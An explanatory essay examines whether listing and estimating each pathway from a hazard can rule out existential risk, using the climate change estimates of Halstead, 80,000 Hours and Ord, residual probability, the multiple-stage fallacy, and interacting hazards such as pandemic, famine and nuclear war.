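# Whether examining each mechanism can rule out existential risk from a hazard

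## The inference and what "ruling out" means

Mechanism-by-mechanism analysis is a method for judging whether some danger could destroy humanity. An analyst lists the ways it might happen, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the estimates into a total. People have applied the method to climate change, nuclear weapons, particle colliders, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and when every item on the list looks improbable they tend to conclude that the danger as a whole is small. Stripped down, the inference is this:

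> Every proposed pathway from hazard H to existential catastrophe is unlikely. Therefore the existential risk from H is low.

The *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* describes an argument of this form, in which Halstead tries to set out every way climate change might cause extinction and finds that the risk is at most negligible.

The conclusion may well be true of climate change and other hazards. But it may not follow from the premise, because the premise is only about the pathways somebody has proposed, while the conclusion is about all pathways. Both sentences also contain words with several senses, and the inference is much better in some senses than in others.

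### Hazards, pathways and catastrophes

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a warming climate, a weapon, an experiment or a technology. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes it from *risk*, which includes how likely the source is to do actual damage. For example, the ocean is the same hazard to someone crossing it in a rowboat as to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is much greater in the rowboat. The *Definition* published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, except armed conflict, which falls under international humanitarian law. Writers on existential risk include armed conflict, and nuclear war is one of their standard cases.

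A *mechanism* is a process by which a hazard does harm. A *pathway* is a complete causal chain, made of one or more mechanisms, from the hazard to existential catastrophe. Even a mechanism that could kill billions may not complete a pathway. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and disrupts sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. One team of modellers it cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people; another expects less soot and milder effects. Even the higher estimate would leave roughly 3 billion people alive. A pathway to extinction would need further mechanisms that kill the survivors everywhere or stop them from having children, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

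One item on a list of pathways usually covers many different cases. Kaplan and Garrick make this point about reactors, where the single scenario "pipe break" includes breaks of every kind and size. ÓhÉigeartaigh's entry on AI lists three similarly broad pathways to global catastrophe: people using AI to wage more destructive war, AI speeding up other dangerous sciences, and humans losing control of a highly capable system. If an analyst imagines one vivid case of lost control, finds it far-fetched and assigns the whole pathway a tiny probability, the other cases in that pathway still lack an estimate, although they appear to be covered.

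*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. The term covers more than extinction because humanity could survive some outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples: a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime uses new technology to take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

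ÓhÉigeartaigh deliberately limits his review to extinction. A list that covers every route to extinction may still miss Greaves's cases, so the probabilities of extinction and existential catastrophe are not interchangeable. Bostrom points out that anyone who proposes a pathway to permanent collapse, which the wider definition includes, must also explain why the survivors never rebuild.

The probabilities in these arguments are *credences*, or degrees of belief, because the coming century cannot be repeated to count how often disasters occur. Kaplan and Garrick define the scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. Bostrom means the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. He can therefore call an empty cave unsafe for someone who cannot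 tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, since that person may have good reason to stay out.

Credence in a risk can also be low when the danger is real. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. They write that if someone had asked him whether it was risky to put his hand in, he would have said of course not. That answer was sensible given his evidence, and he would probably not have considered snakes.

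### Three claims behind "no plausible mechanism"

Analysts often conclude that "there is no plausible mechanism". They may mean that the known laws of nature rule out any such mechanism, that each mechanism they examined is unlikely, or just that nobody has described one.

Exclusion by law is the most powerful of these claims because, if it holds, it covers even pathways that nobody has thought of. An engineer does not need to inspect each new design for a perpetual-motion machine, since the conservation of energy rules them all out. But the claim depends entirely on the laws being right and on their covering every route to the harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the physicist Martin Rees for a similar claim about colliders, that on the most favoured theories the risk from experiments within our current powers is zero, though alternative theories allow for disaster.

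Claims about examined mechanisms are more modest. On engineered pathogens, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the likelihood of full human extinction "extremely low" without ruling it out. He also cites Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century, which is part of Ord's total for existential catastrophe in the wide sense. The difference in outcome may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A reader told only that each mechanism is unlikely can't know what the speaker means by "unlikely", and learns nothing about mechanisms the speaker did not examine.

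The claim that nobody has described a mechanism is strictly a claim about the literature. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that he is aware of no credible work presenting plausible pathways by which a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction. Alone, this would be weak evidence of safety. If a technology is so new that nobody has proposed any pathway from it to catastrophe, it is trivially true that every proposed pathway is unlikely, and by the same inference we would conclude that the technology is safe. But ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that such a disease would have to spread to nearly all humans across the world and also be extremely lethal, or cause infertility at extremely high rates. This condition applies to any pathway of this kind, including those nobody has written down, so it partly serves the purpose that a law of nature serves for colliders.

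### Impossible, negligible, or too small to matter

"Ruled out" is just as ambiguous. In its strictest sense it means *impossible*. Kaplan and Garrick say that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but can never, in principle, bring it to zero. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a related point about reports that call a catastrophe impossible. If the argument in such a report is sound, the catastrophe is impossible. But the argument may be flawed, so the reader's own probability can still be above zero.

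More often, people mean that the risk is *negligible*, or small by some standard that they may or may not state. Bostrom warns that a risk can be difficult to quantify without being negligible. It is easy to treat an unquantified risk as negligible, because an analyst who cannot estimate a pathway leaves its entry in the table blank, and the total is then the same as if the entry were zero.

The most useful sense of "ruling out" a risk is showing that it falls below the level that would change a decision, which depends on more than its probability. Ord and colleagues observe that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, or a thousand deaths in expectation, warrants further consideration, while the same chance of a house fire does not. They also hold that some remaining doubt can be acceptable if it is small enough compared with the stakes.

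Two people can therefore agree on the probability that a hazard causes extinction and disagree about whether that probability is negligible. An extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 per century amounts to 80,000 deaths in expectation, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. Bostrom also counts future people. His most conservative estimate, which leaves out space settlement and software minds, is 10<sup>16</sup> lives. On that estimate, the same risk amounts to a hundred billion lives lost in expectation, over a million times as many. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that it is less clear what "person-affecting" theories say about it (roughly, theories on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody). So a dispute over whether a hazard "has been ruled out" can be largely about ethics. It helps to ask for the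 probability before arguing about the threshold.

### Listed and unlisted pathways

Let X be an existential catastrophe that hazard H causes within some period. Let L be the case in which X comes about by a pathway on the analyst's list, and U the case in which X comes about by unlisted pathways only. The word "only" matters: it puts a catastrophe in which listed and unlisted pathways both run to completion under L, so that nothing counts twice. Then

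**P(X) = P(L) + P(U)**

P(U) is the *residual probability*. The idea of listing it separately goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They were answering a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. Critics had said, in effect, that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of possible scenarios, and that the scenarios to worry about are those the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category called "other" to the table, containing every scenario not already listed. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but it replaces the critics' objection with a better question, because one can ask what probability the category deserves and look for evidence, as with any other probability.

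Including a row for "other" scenarios has become ordinary practice. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, says that the possible scenarios are infinite in number and that analysts often add one for all "other" possibilities. Incompleteness is still a concern. Garrick, looking back on the nuclear studies, named it as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others.

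Kaplan and Garrick rejected the critics' practical conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They replied that every alternative to a reactor also has scenarios nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list of scenarios cannot by itself favour one option over another. Their point is valid, but it would settle the matter only if the residual probability were about equal for all the options, and often there is no reason to expect that. For example, physicists who leave a new collider switched off still face an unknown future, but it no longer includes any new physics the collisions might have set off.

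The existential risk from H is low only if P(L) and P(U) are both low. Examining each mechanism gives an estimate of P(L). Better models and more careful experts will improve that estimate, and a new discovery may move a pathway from U to L, but calculations on the listed pathways cannot give a value for P(U). An analyst who reports P(L) as the risk from H is in effect assuming that P(U) is zero. There may be excellent grounds for assuming that P(U) is close to zero, but these are additional premises that the analyst has to state and defend.

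A critic who objects that the analyst cannot have thought of everything is claiming only that P(U) is above zero. The analyst can accept this without abandoning their argument, because the dispute is about how large P(U) is, and the critic also has to give reasons for their estimate of it.

Suppose analysts have listed five pathways from a hypothetical hazard H to existential catastrophe, which here includes unrecoverable collapse, and have correctly estimated the probability of each as 2 in a million per century. Then P(L) is at most 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. It equals that if no two pathways can both run to completion, and is somewhat less if they can.

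If P(L) is at its maximum of 10 in a million and P(U) is 1 in a million, the total is 11 in a million, and the listed pathways account for nearly all of the risk. With the same P(L), a P(U) of 1 in 10,000 makes the total 110 in a million, eleven times what the analysts reported. If P(U) is 1 in 1,000, the total is 1,010 in a million, and proving that all five listed pathways are impossible would lower it by about one per cent.

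## Estimating the listed pathways and adding them up

To estimate P(L), the probability that a hazard causes an existential catastrophe by some pathway on the list, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each pathway, then adds the results. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the probabilities is hard, and people make different mistakes when a pathway has many steps than when the list has many pathways.

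### Multiplying along a pathway

A pathway reaches catastrophe only if every stage in it happens. For a pathway with stages A, B and C,

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

In one of the five pathways, the hypothetical hazard H causes a worldwide crop failure this century, the crop failure brings down governments and trade everywhere, and civilisation never recovers. An analyst estimates the probability of the crop failure at 0.05, of global collapse given the crop failure at 0.02, and of no recovery given both at 0.002. The analyst's estimate for the whole pathway is therefore 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.002, or 2 in a million.

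Most of the difficulty is in judging the chance of recovery given that crops have failed everywhere and every government has fallen. In that world, food stores and emergency plans have already turned out weaker than people expected, so it would be reasonable to expect less of seed banks and surviving farmers too. Suppose the right probability of no recovery is 0.02, but the analyst wrote 0.002 because they were picturing a more ordinary disaster. Correcting the error raises the pathway's probability from 2 in a million to 20 in a million. With the other four pathways still at 2 in a million each, the sum rises from 10 in a million to 28 in a million.

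So one misjudged stage has nearly tripled the total, and the food pathway now makes up about 70 per cent of it. Halving the estimate for one of the other pathways would lower the total only from 28 to 27. Errors in the same direction also compound. If the estimates for all three stages of a pathway are too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of eight.

### Adding across pathways

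The sum of the pathway probabilities is an upper limit on P(L), whether or not the pathways are independent of one another.

Kaplan and Garrick's basket of coupons shows why. The basket holds a million coupons, each standing for one equally likely way the century could go. A coupon gets one mark for each pathway that runs to completion on it. A pathway with a probability of 2 in a million produces two marks, so five such pathways produce ten. P(L) is the share of coupons with at least one mark. Ten marks cover at most ten coupons, and fewer if any coupon has more than one.

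Dependence between the pathways affects only where the marks fall, and no arrangement makes P(L) more than 10 in a million. If the five pathways are independent, so few coupons are marked twice that P(L) is about 9.99996 in a million. If all five always happen together, the same two coupons carry all the marks and P(L) is 2 in a million.

An analyst who ignores dependence when adding the pathways' probabilities can only overstate P(L), which is convenient because nobody knows how the pathways to human extinction are correlated. Ignoring dependence is much more dangerous when multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, because using a stage's unconditional probability instead of its probability given the earlier stages can make the result many times too low.

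The limit is useless when the probabilities are large. Five pathways at 0.3 each, for example, add up to 1.5, but no probability can exceed 1. The limit also holds only if each pathway's figure includes the cases in which other pathways or other hazards contribute to it. If analysts estimate each pathway as though nothing else were going wrong, the figures may be too low and P(L) may exceed their sum. This is one reason critics object when reports on climate risk leave out cascades.

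### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75 per cent.

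A 2 per cent forecast is not refuted when the event happens, and Arbital grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance. The more likely mistake was giving Trump no better than even odds at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had passed the first four. A candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought. Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and revise one's opinions as much as four real surprises would.

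Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, calls this pattern the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks an argument of this form can make almost anything look improbable, including things that happen. One reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event with a true probability of 90 per cent has ten necessary stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99 per cent. Someone who considers anything above 90 per cent overconfident will get at most 35 per cent for the whole. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a reason to list more stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth.

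Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and advises giving it up altogether. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen at death can be revived later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. He agreed that such a world is hard to imagine and that this is a reason to take these predictions less seriously, but he defended the method. He says that when people predict what share of customers will complete a purchase, estimating the share who get through each step works much better than guessing the final rate directly.

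The method does not seem inherently flawed, since the multiplication rule is a theorem. The important question is whether using it makes people's estimates more or less accurate, and Kaufman points out that two examples can't settle that. His own evidence applies only partly to existential risk. A shop can count how many customers reach the checkout, but there is no similar data on how often civilisation recovers from a global collapse. The later stages of an existential pathway therefore have the least data, and they are also the stages where it is hardest to condition on the earlier ones.

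The opposite error is to accept a vivid chain without multiplying. Suppose a story about the end of civilisation has four steps, and a listener thinks each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last. The story sounds probable because each step does, but the probability of all four is only 24 per cent. Psychologists call a related mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Arbital warns that readers who know about this fallacy may find multiple-stage arguments more persuasive than they should.

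Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make the total for a long list too high. If an analyst considers fifty far-fetched pathways and is unwilling to go below 1 in 1,000 for any of them, the sum is at least 5 per cent. Kaufman had a similar problem with his first model of cryonics, which had so many categories for "other" ways to fail that together they came to a 75 per cent chance of failure, and he had to correct it. For long chains, the same reluctance makes the estimate too low. Mechanism-by-mechanism analysis uses both chains and lists, so it isn't obvious in advance which way its total will be biased.

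### Halstead's estimate for climate change

The existential risk from climate change is the main real case. Halstead (2023) analyzes it at book length in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, using figures from 2022. He divides the problem into how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and what the warming will do.

On 2022 policies, Halstead expects medium-low emissions and most likely about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. He puts the chance of 4°C at around 5 per cent and the chance of 6°C at well below 1 per cent. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He finds it hard to imagine people burning that much, since it would take much better coal extraction and a dramatic slowdown in clean technology. Halstead also warns against reading emissions scenarios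 as forecasts, because many published ones are warnings about what follows if policy never improves. An analyst who reads them as forecasts fails to multiply the risk in each scenario by the probability that the scenario happens.

Halstead considers the most plausible route to extinction to be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes more warming until the planet is uninhabitable. In the models he relies on, this would take a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm), against about 415 ppm when he wrote. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, the top of his range for recoverable fuel, would bring the concentration to around 1,600 ppm. If both numbers are right, burning all the recoverable fuel would not cause a runaway greenhouse effect. This conclusion depends on engineering as well as climate physics, because there is far more carbon in the ground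 than anyone expects to extract. Some earlier work assumed 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes. Halstead also argues from past hot climates, which are a different kind of evidence.

A smaller feedback is harder to exclude. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the low clouds that shade the oceans break up at about 1,200 to 1,300 ppm, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would already have happened. Under other assumptions the threshold is between 1,400 and 2,200 ppm, so burning all recoverable fuel might or might not cross it. Under 2022 policies the concentration would reach only about 550 ppm. Halstead writes that nobody has studied the effects of such extreme warming, though he thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die. Extinction would still require a further stage.

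The agricultural pathway has a similar weak spot. Halstead expects people to eat more on average than they do today even at 4°C of warming, because farming will keep getting more productive. At that level of warming, he puts the chance of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic, at 1 to 5 per cent, and adds that the models probably understate it. A collapse would weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa. He knows of no study of how it would affect farming worldwide, but concludes that global agriculture would still be viable.

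Part of his evidence is a study of Britain, which found that cropland would fall from 32 to 7 per cent of the land area without irrigation but rise to 38 per cent with it. Britain could afford the irrigation, but poor farming countries might not be able to. The conclusion still seems right to me as a claim that some people could grow food, but it is much weaker as a claim about how many would starve.

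Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction, and he struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time. That figure leaves out permanent collapse. He argues that there is minimal risk of failing ecosystems destroying global agriculture, which is one proposed route to such a collapse.

### Climate change as a cause of war

The indirect risk is mainly that climate change makes a war between great powers more likely. In the most plausible chain Halstead describes, climate change damages agriculture, which causes civil conflict in poor countries, which draws other states into war. This chain is easy to believe, so it is a good one to check step by step.

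Researchers agree that, so far, climate has been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty and weak government, but they disagree strongly about the future. There is some evidence for the next step, from civil war to conflict between states. Halstead cites a study by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, which found that a civil war raises the probability of a military dispute between a pair of states by 50 to 80 per cent. That increase is relative to a low baseline, which Salehyan put in another study at about 1.2 per cent for neighbouring states that are not democracies and have no civil war. A "dispute" can also be just a threat or a show of force.

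After that, a dispute has to become a war, the war has to involve great powers, and humanity has to fail to recover. Halstead finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. He thinks it could matter more for India's conflicts with Pakistan and China, though even there he expects other causes to matter much more.

His best guess is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warns that numbers like these can give a false sense of precision, and that there is essentially no literature on many of the considerations behind them. He publishes them anyway so that other people can see exactly what to disagree with, and I think he is right to.

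However, when estimates range over a factor of a hundred, the overall probability can be much higher than the best guess, because a small chance that the high end is correct can matter more than the most likely value. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that 1 in 100,000 is the right figure, and gives the other 10 per cent to 1 in 1,000. Their overall probability is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 9,000. That is about eleven times their best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 1,000 figure.

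Halstead also admits that there may be damaging tipping points nobody knows about. Some would only make warming worse, and an analyst can allow for them by widening the range of temperatures. Others might lead to catastrophe through a new pathway, in which case the risk from them belongs in P(U).

### Why other estimates differ

Two other estimates often appear beside Halstead's. One is from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. The other is from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Torres (2022), a critic of longtermism, reports Ord's estimate as about 1 in 1,000 for the next hundred years.

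| Estimate | What it counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, direct | Human extinction, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Reaching temperatures that could directly cause extinction | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Climate change's contribution to other existential risks | Something like 1 in 1,000 |
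| Ord | Existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |

The lowest figure in the table is the probability of a single stage. 80,000 Hours looked at heat, rising seas and failing agriculture, and argued that humanity would survive even 13°C of warming. Large areas would stay cool enough to live in. Melting all the polar ice would raise the sea by about 80 metres, but most land would remain above water. Warming of more than 10°C would probably destroy agriculture in India and regions with similar climates, but people could still grow food elsewhere. Extinction by these routes would therefore need even higher temperatures, and the organisation guesses that the chance of reaching them is below 1 in a million. The later stages would also have to occur, so this figure is an upper limit on the probability of direct extinction by these routes. It is compatible with Halstead's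 figure.

The estimate depends on how much 80,000 Hours has allowed for unknowns. It cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which found it improbable that all its lines of evidence are biased in the same direction. But the IPCC was discussing climate sensitivity, which is how much warming follows from a given amount of greenhouse gas, so its finding supports the estimate for the warming stage and doesn't cover what a much hotter world would do to people. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that sea levels and rainfall are much harder to predict, though it doesn't think they change the direct risk of extinction.

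Its estimate of indirect risk has a weaker basis. The organisation guesses that the indirect risk is at most ten times the direct risk, "so something like 1 in 1,000". This implies a direct risk of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times its own upper limit on the chance of reaching the necessary temperatures. Perhaps it chose the higher number to be generous. But there is no general reason why indirect risk should be at most ten times direct risk. A hazard could be almost incapable of killing everyone by itself and still make a nuclear war noticeably more likely.

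Ord's estimate is a hundred times Halstead's figure for direct extinction, even though Ord counts only the next century and Halstead counts all time, which should make Ord's number smaller. Some of the gap exists because Ord includes permanent collapse and other irrecoverable losses, which may be much more likely than extinction. Ord was also writing two years earlier, and Halstead believes that likely emissions and warming are lower than people once thought. The rest of the gap may come from how much each of them allows for being wrong. Ord's figure equals the highest indirect risk that Halstead could reach, so someone who took that figure seriously might end up fairly close to Ord.

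The three are not independent checks on one another. According to Torres, Ord's figure rests partly on unpublished research by Halstead. 80,000 Hours uses an adjustment by Halstead in one of the estimates of recoverable fuel it lists. If Halstead has overlooked something important, the others may have overlooked it too.

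## Pathways that run through several hazards

Halstead, 80,000 Hours and Ord each estimated the risk from climate change, and other analysts do the same for nuclear war or pandemics. Assessing hazards one at a time can miss catastrophes that happen only when several combine. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Gideon Futerman (2022) describes a scenario in which a very deadly pandemic spreads through international trade and governments respond by cutting transport. Because climate change has already damaged farming, these cuts lead to famines across the world. Humanity would have survived either problem alone, but together they cause collapse and extinction.

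A researcher who studied only pandemics could correctly find that enough people would survive to rebuild, and another who studied only climate change could correctly find that people would still grow enough food and ship it where it was needed. A catastrophe caused by the two hazards together would be on neither researcher's list of pathways. Its probability is part of P(U), the probability of catastrophe by unlisted pathways, even though every mechanism in it is familiar.

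### Exposure, vulnerability and cascades

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call for research into the worst outcomes climate change could cause. One of their examples is a cyclone that destroys a region's electricity supply before a heat wave arrives. The heat wave is a *hazard*. *Exposure* means being where the hazard strikes, so everyone in the region is exposed. *Vulnerability* is how easily the hazard harms the people it reaches, and people without power for air conditioning are more vulnerable to heat. A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure sets off the next. Here the cyclone cuts the power, the air conditioning stops, and the heat kills people who would have survived with cooling.

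Kemp and colleagues also count people's response to a danger as part of the risk, since that response can cause harm too. In Futerman's example, the famine comes from the decision to cut transport as well as from the disease.

The same hazard can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes two similar droughts in the Mayan city-state of Caracol. The city survived one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp thinks the biggest difference was that war and inequality had divided Caracol by the time of the crisis. Two droughts in one city are weak evidence for a general theory of collapse, but they show why predicting harm takes more than a forecast of rainfall or temperature.

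### The probability of two disasters together

Suppose a worldwide harvest failure and a nuclear war each have a 1 per cent chance of happening this century, and humanity would recover from either one but not from both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But hunger may make war more likely. If a harvest failure raises the chance of nuclear war tenfold, to 10 per cent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

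An analyst who examines the two hazards separately will correctly find that neither can cause an existential catastrophe by itself. Adding the two risk estimates then gives a total of zero, even if the hazards could cause an existential catastrophe together.

An analyst who considered the pair but ignored the dependence would get an answer ten times too low. Disasters can also be dependent without one causing the other. For instance, warming affects farms in many countries at once. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10 per cent of production rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. Someone who treated the regions' harvests as independent would underestimate how often they fail together.

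The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten hazards make 45 pairs. If every pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance could be as high as 45 in 10,000, or about 1 in 220. Most real pairs are probably much less dangerous than that, but a table with one row for each hazard leaves out all of them.

### Two meanings of "the risk from H"

When several causes combine, it is unclear which hazard the risk comes from. Futerman imagines a nuclear war that kills everyone except one person, who then trips on a rock and falls off a cliff. He asks whether the war or the rock was the "direct" existential risk. He admits the case is absurd, but anyone defining "the risk from H" has to decide how to classify it.

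One definition counts only the catastrophes in which H is the final cause. On this definition, the rock gets all the blame. The other compares the total existential risk with and without H:

**Contribution of H = P(existential catastrophe with H) − P(existential catastrophe without H)**

The two definitions give different results in the example of the harvest failure and the war. Suppose hunger makes war ten times more likely, and the war comes last whenever both disasters happen.

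| Hazard | Risk as final cause | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest failure | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sum | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

The total risk is 1 in 1,000. Preventing either the harvest failure or the war would remove all of it, so each contributes the full 1 in 1,000. Contributions can therefore add up to more than the total, and it is a mistake to treat them as shares of it.

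Final-cause risks add up to the total, but a government relying on them would conclude that it gains nothing by protecting harvests, when doing so would eliminate the danger. The contribution is more useful for deciding what to prevent. It can also be negative, which makes sense for a technology that causes some dangers and reduces others.

An estimate of H's contribution has to specify what "without H" means. For climate change it could mean no warming at all, or 2°C instead of 3°C. The estimate also has to describe the rest of the world. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that 3°C of warming could be entirely manageable in a world with high trust, international cooperation and good technology, but catastrophic in a world of conflict, inequality and mass-produced autonomous weapons. If 3°C adds nothing to existential risk in the cooperative world and 1 in 1,000 in the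 divided one, someone who gives the divided world a 20 per cent chance should put the contribution at 1 in 5,000.

Partly for this reason, Beard and Kemp think "is climate change an existential risk?" is the wrong question. They prefer to ask how much climate change contributes to the overall risk in a given scenario, alongside its other causes. They also object to substituting an easier question, such as whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable. People could still lose a war over food on a habitable planet.

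### Simple and complex approaches

Futerman contrasts two ways of studying existential risk. Researchers using the "simple" approach identify the most important hazards, treat them as more or less independent, and trace a causal chain from each one to extinction. He considers Halstead's climate report a good example. Researchers using the "complex" approach start from the connections between food, finance, politics and the climate, and look for thresholds, feedbacks, and weaknesses that would make many shocks worse.

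Futerman compares the simple approach to Newtonian physics and doesn't think it is wrong. But he thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, rely on it too heavily. For example, a researcher who studies hazards separately may recommend preventing each one and overlook measures that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as keeping spare capacity in the food system.

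In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues apply the complex approach to warming and give four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in past societal collapses and mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as war or disease. It could put many systems under stress until they fail together, as banks did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It could also leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster. They call this *latent risk*, meaning a risk that stays dormant until conditions change.

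They do not give a probability of extinction and accept that such risks are hard to quantify even with models, but they define their terms carefully. A *global catastrophic risk*, for example, is the probability of losing 25 per cent of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food. Most of humanity would survive such an event.

Kemp describes one way the whole chain could run. In his scenario, the world reaches 4°C of warming by 2075, and after a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. Nuclear winter ends the spraying, so the few billion survivors face rapid warming, along with depleted fish stocks, new pandemics and an altered smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory. They can't rebuild the industry they need,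 and humanity eventually dies out.

Kemp calls this scenario speculative and concludes from it that "No single hazard is an existential risk." That goes too far if he means it literally, because he also discusses a runaway greenhouse effect, which would by itself end all life on Earth, though he reports that scientists consider it highly unlikely. The scenario does show that humanity could die out even if researchers are right that each hazard alone is survivable.

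Interactions can also reduce harm, so two disasters together aren't always worse than their separate effects. If people used reflective particles to hold back a lot of warming and then stopped, temperatures would rise within years instead of decades. Researchers call this *termination shock*, and in Kemp's story it makes the aftermath of the war much worse. Futerman has been studying nearly the same combination, in which a nuclear war puts soot into the atmosphere of a world already using the particles. He thinks it's very unclear that the combination is worse, and that the particle programme would probably moderate the effects slightly. The two views may be compatible, since soot cools the planet while it lasts and the warming could come later.

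### A simulation of mass starvation

*Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, by Richards, Lupton and Allwood, is one of the few attempts to trace these connections from evidence. It presents a causal diagram linking climate change, food insecurity and societal collapse. According to Kemp, it draws on 41 studies and is perhaps the best work on cascades so far. Such a diagram can show where there is evidence that one thing causes another, but it cannot by itself give the probability that the whole sequence happens.

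A later study does produce numbers. Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality in a runaway global warming scenario*, simulated food supplies in a world that warms by 8 to 12°C or more by 2100. The scenario comes from World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report on whether economic growth could continue. To represent such extreme heat, they took detailed projections for a high-emissions future and accelerated them. They then compared each country's food production with what its people would need. In the simulation food production falls rapidly and about 6 billion people starve by 2100, with the deaths spread very unequally between countries. (The abstract gives 6 billion, while the results section gives about 5 billion.)

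This is an estimate of what would happen if the world warmed that much, which is very unlikely according to Halstead's figures. Richards and colleagues themselves call the scenario "artificial".

The most serious criticism of the simulation is that it holds the area of cropland constant. Over eighty years of warming, farmers would move into places that are now too cold and abandon those that became too hot. The simulation also leaves out fish, livestock and new ways of producing food. These choices make the death toll too high, perhaps by a lot. The toll is similar to the estimate of over 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, but that war would cut harvests almost immediately. It would be surprising if people with decades to adapt starved in similar numbers.

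Other choices make the toll too low. The simulation counts calories but no other nutrients. Accelerating the data also speeds up improvements in farming technology, and the model omits any feedback in which mass starvation damages the economy and causes more starvation. Nobody has worked out how far these errors offset the missing cropland.

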